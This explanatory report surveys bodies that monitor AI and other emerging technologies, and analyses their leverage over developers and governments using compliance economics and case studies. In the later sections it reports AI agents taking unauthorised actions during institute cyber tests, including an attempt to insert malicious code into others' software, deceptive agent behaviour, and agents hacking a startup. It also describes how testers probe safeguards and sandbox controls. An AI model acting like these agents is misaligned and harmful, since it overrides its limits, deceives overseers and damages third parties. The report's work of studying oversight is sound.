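# Organisations that monitor and mitigate risks from emerging technologies, and their leverage over developers and governments

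## The organisations involved and what leverage means

The UK's AI Security Institute helped test the AI model Fable 5 before its US developer, Anthropic, launched it, but had no power to stop the launch. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, a trade ministry not set up to study AI models, barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to Fable 5, and the company switched the model off for everyone.

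Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the testing and the shutdown, and Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) identifies the ministry behind the order. The institute and the ministry are two of the many organisations that watch new technologies for danger or try to reduce it. An emerging technology is one whose abilities and uses are still changing quickly, so nobody yet knows its risks well. Nuclear reactors, jet airliners and genetic engineering each went through such a period, and AI is in one now. Each drew overseers such as regulators, testing laboratories, technical standards committees, insurers, international agencies and campaigners.

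RAND Europe's *State-of-play and future trends on the development of oversight frameworks*, a study commissioned by the research charity Wellcome, maps oversight of AI, data platforms, engineering biology, human embryology, neurotechnology and organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate an organ). The arrangements it covers range from legislation and treaties to codes of conduct, ethical guidelines and declarations, and they differ in how binding they are and who enforces them. A developer (the company, laboratory or research group that builds the technology) may lose its business if it ignores a licensing law, but it can often ignore a declaration with little consequence.

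### Monitoring, mitigation and leverage

Monitoring means finding out what a technology can do, who uses it and what harm it causes or could cause. Mitigation means making harm less likely or less severe. A laboratory that measures how much an AI model would help an amateur make a toxin is monitoring. A developer that trains the model to refuse requests for such help is mitigating, and so is a DNA synthesis company that checks each order for dangerous sequences.

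Outsiders can do a good deal of monitoring, but most mitigation depends on the people who build or use the technology. A university team that finds a way round a model's safeguards cannot retrain the model. It has to get the developer to retrain it, or get a government to require this, and both take leverage. Leverage is the ability to make a developer or government act differently by changing what it gains or loses from a choice, or what it knows.

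Leverage differs from legal authority, which is a right to command. A medicines regulator can order a company to withdraw a drug from sale, and the company must by law obey. The AI Security Institute has never had such a right. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when the institute had its earlier name, stated that it was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

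A government can also have authority over a developer but little leverage. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the majority of the most advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Parliament passes the clause, ministers will have the authority to give orders to a company in California, but their leverage over it will depend on the customers, staff and bank accounts it has in Britain.

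Capacity is a separate matter and consists of staff, money and skill. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI laboratories. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, judged this technical capacity world-class but found that the testers still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. One ministry can hold capacity and authority in separate offices. The US Department of Commerce issues export orders and also houses the government's own AI testing centre, CAISSI, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes. The department therefore had access to model testers in June 2026, but its power to issue the order came from export-control law and did not depend on their skill.

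An organisation can have leverage without authority or much capacity. An insurer has no right to give a company orders, but the company may be unable to open its factory if it cannot buy cover.

Influence is the ability to affect a decision when the decision-maker loses nothing by refusing. A respected scientist may have a lot of it. Information can provide either influence or leverage. A tester who tells a developer about a flaw has only influence if the developer can ignore it without consequence. The same information becomes leverage once it changes what the developer stands to lose, for instance because customers will hear of the flaw, or because a court may later ask why the developer knew and did nothing.

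### A simple model of compliance

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974, first published in 1968) sets out economists' standard account of when people obey rules. The essay proposes that a person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as other people but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

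Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, sets out Becker's expression for the expected utility of an offence:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the money gained from the offence, f is the fine, p is the probability of detection and conviction, and U turns money into satisfaction. If the offender values every dollar equally, U drops out and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. For a developer facing a safety rule, the gain from an offence is the cost it avoids by refusing to comply. Call that cost C, and write L for the whole loss that follows punishment, which may include lost sales or a closed market as well as a fine. Refusal then pays when C is larger than p × L, and the developer complies when

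C < p × L

Stigler illustrates the right-hand side with a $1,000 fine and a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which together deter about as much as a certain loss of $100.

Suppose a company must pay for an outside safety test before it launches a product. The test costs $2 million, including the cost of delay. The penalty for skipping it is $10 million, but the regulator catches and punishes only one offender in ten. The expected loss from skipping is therefore $1 million, so the company skips the test. The regulator could hire enough inspectors to catch three offenders in ten, or ask the legislature to raise the penalty to $30 million. Either change would raise the expected loss to $3 million, more than the test costs. The regulator could also make the test cheaper. If a public laboratory ran it quickly and for free, and the company's total cost fell to $500,000, the company would comply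 under the original penalty and detection rate.

The last route matters for bodies with no powers. If refusal has no consequences, p × L is zero, and a developer complies only if C is negative, meaning that it gains by taking part. A voluntary tester therefore has to offer something in return, perhaps scarce expertise or news of a flaw before an attacker finds it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models (the most capable models of their time) before release, while its access to the models depends on the developers' goodwill.

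In theory, raising the penalty is the cheapest way to get compliance, because it doesn't require paying for more inspectors. Stigler illustrates the cost of detecting violations with figures from the US Federal Trade Commission. In fiscal 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants to check the labelling of furs and textiles, and settled 213 cases, for $1,272,000 plus overhead. That is about $100 per inspection, or $6,000 per case. Stigler argues that society could catch nearly every offender if it spent enough, but chooses not to because the cost would be enormous.

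However, very large penalties can weaken deterrence. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, the penalty gives someone who has already committed assault no further reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, if a regulator's only penalty is to close a company down, a company that has already filed a false report loses nothing more by hiding an accident. Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If the regulator has a probability q of punishing a company that did run the test, complying saves the company only (p − q) × L. With p at 0.3, q at 0.15 and a $10 million penalty, the saving is $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million the test costs, so the invented company goes back to skipping it.

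Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction affects the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment does. In the product p × L the two should matter equally, since doubling either one doubles the expected loss. They might not for companies, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If the invented company is worth $15 million, a $30 million penalty can take only $15 million from it. At one chance in ten, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the company still skips the test, whereas more inspectors would have raised the chance of a penalty enough to change its decision.

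Enforcers are more likely to catch a company that offends repeatedly. If each offence has a probability p of being detected, the probability of detecting at least one of n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A company that skips the test at ten launches in a row, with a 10% chance of detection each time, has a 65% chance of being caught at least once. Stigler concluded that offenders do best by committing rare, very large offences. This is a problem for technology regulators, because a decision to conceal one alarming result may matter far more than years of late paperwork, and it gives the regulator only one chance to notice.

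All of this treats p and L as facts, but a developer acts on its own estimates of them. A regulator that has never fined anybody may have to do it once before developers take its threats seriously. The formula also handles some motives badly. Damage to a company's reputation can be counted in L as lost customers, but no official sets the amount, and some customers may admire a company for defying a government.

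Conscience is harder to fit into the formula. Engineers can refuse to work on a product, resign, or take what they know to a newspaper, whatever their employer calculates. A company can also refuse on principle. Kahn reports that Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for AI suppliers, which allowed "any lawful purpose", because it wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It held out, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Setting C, the cost of complying, very high for Anthropic would make the formula fit, but if C can be adjusted afterwards to fit any refusal, the formula no longer predicts anything.

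The formula also fits persuasion by evidence badly. A developer that never wanted its product to help burglars may fix a flaw without facing any penalty, simply because a tester has convinced it that the flaw is real. The formula is most useful where the developer and the overseer want different things, which is also where a lack of leverage does the most damage.

### Who holds what

The table sorts the organisations by what they can demand and what happens to those who refuse. Each entry describes what is typical for that kind of organisation, though individual ones vary.

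| Kind of organisation | Two examples | What it can demand | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | International AI Safety Report; US National Academies | Nothing; it publishes findings | At most, embarrassment |
| Testing institute | UK AI Security Institute; US CAISSI | Usually nothing; it tests by agreement | Usually no test and no penalty |
| Regulator | US Food and Drug Administration; UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Safety evidence, changes, a halt | Fine, prosecution or lost licence |
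| Export-control authority | US Bureau of Industry and Security; Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | A licence before foreigners get the product | Blocked sales, fine or prosecution |
| Standards body and auditor | International Organization for Standardization; TÜV SÜD, a German certifier | Proof that a product or firm meets the standard | No certificate |
| Funder and purchaser | US National Institutes of Health; US Department of Defense | Conditions in a grant or contract | Lost money or business |
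| Court and insurer | US federal courts; Lloyd's of London | Compensation or a halt; safer practice | Seized assets; dearer cover or none |
| International agency | International Atomic Energy Agency; International Civil Aviation Organization | Reports and inspections that states have accepted | Adverse report; pressure from other states |
| Campaign group | ControlAI; Greenpeace | Nothing; it asks | Bad publicity, protest or a lawsuit |

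Some rows pair bodies that work together. The International Organization for Standardization writes standards and leaves certification to firms such as TÜV SÜD. A court acts after harm, or when somebody asks it to prevent harm. An insurer sets its terms beforehand, taking into account how a court is likely to rule.

Organisations with the weakest entries in the last column can still be important. The International AI Safety Report began as a summary of existing research that, by its founding terms, would make no policy recommendations for governments to accept or reject. Regulators with legal powers can still use its findings. Campaign groups also work through others. ControlAI has proposed that the UK turn the AI Security Institute into an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards on frontier models. ControlAI cannot make this change itself, but if it persuaded Parliament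 to do so, the institute would move down one row of the table.

### Developers and governments as targets

The state where a developer has its offices can license it, fine it, seize its property and imprison its directors, and a state where it only sells can at least bar it from the market. No organisation has such power over a government. International law mostly binds states to what they have accepted, so nobody can normally license or fine a sovereign state without its consent. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between two states only if both have agreed to its jurisdiction. Treaties bind the states that join them, and many let members leave.

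The apparent exceptions mostly rest on consent that states gave earlier. The EU's Court of Justice can fine member states because they gave it this power by treaty. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions on a member that objects, but that member signed the charter that allows this, and any of the five permanent members can veto the decision. An international inspector who finds a violation therefore usually has to refer it to other governments, which decide whether the violator faces any consequences.

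They can most readily take away trade, money or technology. The June 2026 order demonstrated this, although its direct target was a company. The University of Surrey notes that users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models without warning. In July researchers told British MPs that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A supplier state had shown, without fining the UK or accusing it of anything, that it could cut off something British users depended on. A threat to do so again would give it leverage over the British government. The Surrey researchers advised negotiating guarantees of access between governments instead of trusting commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would make cutting off an ally diplomatically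 damaging, though the supplier would have to agree to it first.

Pressure on a government can also come from inside its own country. Domestic courts can overrule ministers, and developers use them. Anthropic, for example, went to federal court to challenge the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". Legislators can expose gaps and embarrass a government into filling them. *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in Britain's oversight of AI, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model for testing or to halt its use. The MPs on the committee cannot create those powers without a majority in Parliament, which in practice usually requires the government's support.

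## Bodies that warn and advise

An organisation that cannot compel anyone has to influence others by changing what people know. A published finding can change any term in the model of compliance above. It can raise p, the chance of punishment, by showing regulators and customers where to look, or raise L, the loss that follows, by making them care more about what they find. If it comes with a cheap fix, it lowers the cost of complying.

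### From a finding to a decision

For a warning to change a decision, somebody has to detect the problem and convince others it is real. The warning then has to reach a person who can act, and that person has to expect some loss from doing nothing.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at several AI companies in 2025 that could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. They had received the finding before release, when they could still change the product, and they could expect the blame if they ignored it and an attack followed.

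Outside organisations rarely find it easy to get a warning acted on. They may never detect a problem if the developer holds the evidence. If they do detect it, their audience may distrust them or be unable to repeat their test. A sound finding can also arrive too late to inform a vote. Officials who read a clear warning can still ignore it if no voter, customer or court will ever ask them about it.

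If a warning has a 70% chance of clearing each of these four hurdles, and the chances are independent, it clears all of them 24% of the time. Perfect detection would raise that only to 34%, so better monitoring does little by itself. In practice the chances are not independent, because a famous scientist is more likely than an unknown engineer with the same evidence both to be believed and to get a meeting with the minister.

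### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 the US Congress created its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to give it early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces the idea to complaints in the 1960s that members of Congress had to judge scientific programmes on the testimony of the scientists who would spend the money. Committee chairs could request studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the work. Federal departments had to give the office the information it requested. The OTA's reports set out options and their consequences without recommending one.

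The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. By the end it had 190 employees and issued around 50 publications a year, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *On the Edge* (1995).

Accounts of the Office of Technology Assessment's influence differ. A 1995 press article reproduced in its *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* credits the office's studies with "pivotal roles" in debates on genetic engineering, climate change and defence against nuclear weapons. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* says that a report "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact. Both may be right, since a study can leave many legislators slightly better informed without having much visible effect on any one law.

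Critics complained that the office was slow. Because of careful peer review, a report could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had made the decision. Critics also accused the office of bias. In a study in the 1980s, its analysts doubted that President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles, would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff of putting the political aim of discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. The office's director had three analysts review the study, and they commended it, but this did not restore the office's credibility with Heritage, which considered the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence too.

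Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and began shrinking the government, including Congress's own agencies. They closed the office in 1995 to save $22 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Ron Packard, the representative in charge of the spending bill, conceded that the office had done a good job but argued that other agencies did the same work.

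The later record counts against Packard's argument. Congress turned more to the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, but soon went back to using them about as much as before. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002 with a pilot study of biometric border controls. By 2019 it had produced 16 assessments, fewer than one a year. That year it set up a dedicated science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The House of Representatives also voted $6 million in 2019 to revive the old office, whose founding law Congress has never repealed, but the final budget left the money out.

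Members of Congress faced no consequences for ignoring the office's reports, and they controlled its budget. An advisory body that answers to many governments is harder for any one of them to close.

### International scientific panels

World leaders asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts guided the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the text. Because a yearly edition dates quickly, the team also publishes shorter updates. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes one from November 2025. According to that update, the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but how well the frameworks worked was not yet known.

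The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a newer UN body. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may not examine military uses of AI. The UN funds the panel's administrative support from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations.

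The panel's modest terms made it easy to accept, and the UN General Assembly adopted them without a vote in August 2025. But the appointment of its members in February 2026 went to a vote, which passed by 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US representative, quoted in the Inquirer, objected to ceding authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and to the way the UN had chosen the panel. The United States had backed the first *International AI Safety Report* but declined to back the 2026 edition. The UN panel still has American expertise, since two of its members are American scientists. But the US objection made the panel less likely to influence officials in Washington, who have authority over most of the leading developers.

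The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss it, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). In the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. It judged that the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic". Bengio and colleagues also use the phrase "evidence dilemma", and add that acting too early can entrench rules that do not work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one of the two bodies and co-chairs the other, and some of their other experts overlap, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

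At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Removing the excuse of ignorance can put pressure on a government to act, but only if somebody later holds it to account. The panel's terms do not oblige governments even to reply to its findings, and it is hard to point to a law or a product release that either panel has changed.

### Counting incidents

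Records of actual harm tend to persuade people more than forecasts do. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects cases mainly from news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that scans the news automatically. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) cite 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, and an even sharper rise in the OECD's figures since January 2025. They treat both as signs that incidents are increasing, but warn that neither gives a complete picture.

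A 55% rise in recorded incidents need not mean that AI has become 55% more dangerous. The count is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that get recorded

Suppose that use of AI doubled in a year while harms per use fell by a quarter. If the same share of harms were recorded, the count would rise by 50%. The count would also rise if more journalists covered AI and nothing else changed, and greater coverage could push it up even while total harm fell. Nobody can tell these cases apart without separate figures for use and press attention.

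The total also depends on what a database treats as a single incident. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events across ten test runs, which a database could count as one, ten or 19 incidents. A faulty chatbot answer may count the same as a death, and the total omits near misses that nobody publishes.

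The problem is worse for rare disasters, because a few years without one give almost no reassurance. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same each year, three years without one would rule out only annual chances above 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The individual entries are more useful than the totals. An engineer can learn from them how a particular kind of failure happens, and a lawyer can use them to show that a developer should have foreseen it. If the law required incidents to be reported, the record would depend less on journalists, but readers would still need to know how much the technology is used to interpret the counts.

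### Rating companies and governments

Ratings are meant to pressure companies into acting by comparing them with their competitors. The best-known rating of AI companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that also campaigns on AI risk. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven outside experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists 37 indicators, ten of them under information sharing, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more about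 a product without changing it.

Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company did better than a D+, and six of the nine got an F. Companies also received Ds and Fs in this category in the previous edition, according to Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, according to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development between the two editions.

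This is a fairly clear case of companies ignoring a rating, and the model of compliance explains it well. A company may lose its place in the market if it pauses while its rivals carry on, whereas dropping the promise earns it a bad mark in one category, and Anthropic still came first overall.

Changes in rank are poor evidence of influence too. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's fall alone would have given Meta one of those two places.

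Facial analysis software provides a better case for ratings. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how often three commercial products misjudged a person's sex from a photograph. Most of the errors involved darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji later tested the companies' updated products, the error rate for this group had dropped from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM, from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 34.5% to 4.1% at the Chinese company Face++. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for the same group of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, a smaller firm.

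The comparison is imperfect, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in the same way beforehand. Still, if the whole industry had been fixing the problem anyway, those two should have improved as well. The audit had advantages that a promise to pause development lacks: companies could fix the problem without giving up any business, the audit measured one fault with a test that others could repeat, and better software was easier to sell.

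Two newer ratings grade models instead of companies, which may suit buyers better. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a tracker by the security firm Gray Swan that measures how models behave as autonomous agents. Models that anyone can download did worst, and OpenAI's newest model cheated least. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation. Rivals with bad scores could easily cite this connection to dismiss the results, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

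Some of these bodies also rate governments. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The average was 40 out of 100, and they warned that no country was fully prepared. The United States scored highest, at 83.5, but then had one of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich countries. The warning was right, but the ranking measured laboratories, plans and laws, and could not measure whether leaders would use them well.

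To prevent misuse of biology, NTI also helped to found an organisation that offers DNA manufacturers free software for spotting dangerous orders. This makes screening cheaper, so manufacturers need less pressure to do it.

Campaign groups mostly try to make officials and companies lose votes, reputation or money in legal fees if they fail to act. Having many supporters may not be enough. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading company paused. The signatories had not agreed on what to do if the companies refused, and most of them did not work for those companies.

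### Insiders

Employees can see what outside raters cannot, such as a test result that managers left out of a report. They also risk more by speaking out, including their jobs, their shares and future work in a small industry. Whistleblower laws try to reduce these risks. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff at frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take evidence of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

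The protection for whistleblowers is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An engineer who thinks a lawful project is reckless, or who wants to tell a newspaper, gets much less protection. Protecting whistleblowers also doesn't oblige anyone to act on what they report.

Staff can also protect themselves by speaking together, since a company cannot easily dismiss hundreds of specialists who are hard to replace. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a US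 non-profit, reported a surge of public attention in its September newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the call. On 29 September companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, and in December the White House announced that six of them would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported.

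It is much harder to show that the insiders caused any of this. Their most plausible effect was on public attention, but other events also drew attention to AI. On 22 July, six days before the letter, the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI's models had gone rogue and hacked a startup. The organisers had probably begun collecting signatures before that, so the hack is unlikely to have prompted the letter. But it may well have made the public and politicians more willing to listen.

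There is some evidence that the letter influenced Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave a November essay a similar title, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Yet he and Anthropic's staff may have been using the phrase among themselves for months. The evidence of influence on the White House is weaker. On 14 September, seven weeks after the letter, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The employees had also asked for an international effort to control the pace of development, whereas the steps the White House announced in December were safety teams and auditors at American companies.

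On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board. The timing doesn't show that public pressure caused the appointment. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that grades the company's conduct, describes the timing as more like a "PR move" during an uproar over safety. But it also cites an agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, which required one more director from outside the for-profit company's board within a year. OpenAI would therefore have had to appoint somebody by late October, about six weeks after it added Christiano, even if no employee had resigned or signed anything. The agreement doesn't explain why it chose a safety researcher, and public pressure may have affected that choice.

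## Institutes that test AI models

Outside testers get inside access to a developer only if it agrees or a law requires it. When access depends on consent, the developer chooses which model to hand over, when and on what terms, and it can stop at any time. If the law requires access, a developer that refuses faces a penalty. The European Commission's AI Office has a legal right of access, but the two best-known national institutes, in London and Washington, depend on consent.

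Testers don't always need the developer's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to run, and anyone with an account can test a commercial model after its release. Testers need permission to test a model before its release, or a version without its safeguards.

### How a test works

A pre-deployment test, in which outsiders examine a model before its release, begins with an agreement between the testers and the developer. The US institute signed its first two agreements in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised it access to their major new models before and after release. Once an agreement is in place, the developer usually connects the testers to its own servers, so they can use the model without receiving a copy.

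A model's safeguards can hide the capabilities that testers want to measure. A refusal to discuss nerve agents, for example, doesn't show how much information the model could provide about them. Developers therefore frequently give testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Testers can examine the safeguards separately by trying to get round them.

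The AI Security Institute has built tests for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous action, safeguards and effects on society. It has argued that state testers can draw on national security knowledge that others lack. For example, a university can check whether a model explains the biology of a pathogen, but a government scientist may also know which step in making a weapon has stopped people who tried, and can test whether the model helps with that step.

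Success in such a test is much more informative than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes the results as lower bounds on a model's abilities. A model that completes a hacking task can do at least that much, but a model that fails may have had the wrong tools or a badly worded request. If a model fails a task in all 50 attempts, testers can rule out only success rates above about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 50 attempts more than a third of the time, yet an attacker who tried 200 times could expect four successes.

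Testers can also be short of time and resources. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, points out that this constrained an early government test of an Anthropic model, and that real users would probably find more ways past the model's safeguards.

The developer and some officials see the results. In the US, evaluators from across government can take part and give feedback through a national security task force, and some of the work takes place in classified settings. The public usually gets a summary, either from the institute or in the document the developer publishes with a new model. Secrecy about the details is sensible, because a full description of a flaw would help attackers. But it also means customers may never hear of a bad result, which gives the developer one less reason to fear it.

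After testing a model, an institute can recommend a fix or a delay, but the developer is usually not required to do either. NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements".

### Flaws found and fixed

Developers have fixed some of the problems that government testers found. The AI Security Institute's dozens of discoveries are the best-known result of voluntary testing, and in September 2025 two companies described how they had responded to some of these reports from government testers. OpenAI said that US testers had found a way to take over the computer that its ChatGPT Agent was using, which worked in about half of attempts, and that it had fixed the problem within one business day. British testers had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes. Anthropic reported that it had restructured part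 of its safeguards after government testers found a way around them.

These are good results, though the companies chose which cases to publicise, and a count of flaws discovered doesn't show how many were fixed. As with the errors in facial analysis software, developers could fix these flaws without losing much business. A finding that a model is too dangerous to sell would be a much harder test of voluntary cooperation.

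The other use of a test is to inform the tester's own government, and this requires nothing from the developer. In November 2026 the institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They also judged that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026) and that there was no reliable proof those methods would work on more powerful systems.

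Prime Minister Andy Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the day after it was dated, and called for an agreement in 2027 among the G20, a group of large economies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Byrne said in his question that Burnham had already promised to put AI at the centre of his G20 plans, so the letter did not cause that decision. It did give Burnham technical backing that he could quote in public.

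### The institute's own incident

Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. The unauthorised actions by AI agents that the institute disclosed in 2026 happened during its own cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into software that other people maintained. According to the institute's follow-up inquiry (AISI, 2026), the incident caused no real-world harm. The tests involved agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that some of the agents' behaviour was deceptive.

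The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber tests, tightening its controls on internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designed them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. The institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, but it still had more security work to do.

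The new controls limit the damage an agent can do by restricting its internet access, but its performance may then be a poorer guide to what it would do for a criminal who imposes no restrictions. As developers usually do, the institute discovered a problem in its own work, judged how serious it was, and decided when it was safe to continue. It published an incident report and a follow-up, which is more than many companies do, but critics of self-assessment by developers could fairly ask who inspects the institutes that test models.

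### Consent in Washington

The US institute began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in some later accounts). The administration later renegotiated the centre's agreements with developers to match the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

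One purpose of the renegotiated agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Testing whether a model can break into computers serves this purpose as well as safety, since a government may want to know both how dangerous the model is and how far ahead of Chinese models it is.

In August the White House completed a framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack, as President Trump had ordered on 2 June. Developers can choose whether to take part, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House finished the framework weeks after rogue agents broke into real companies, but the break-ins cannot have prompted it because the deadline was set before they happened.

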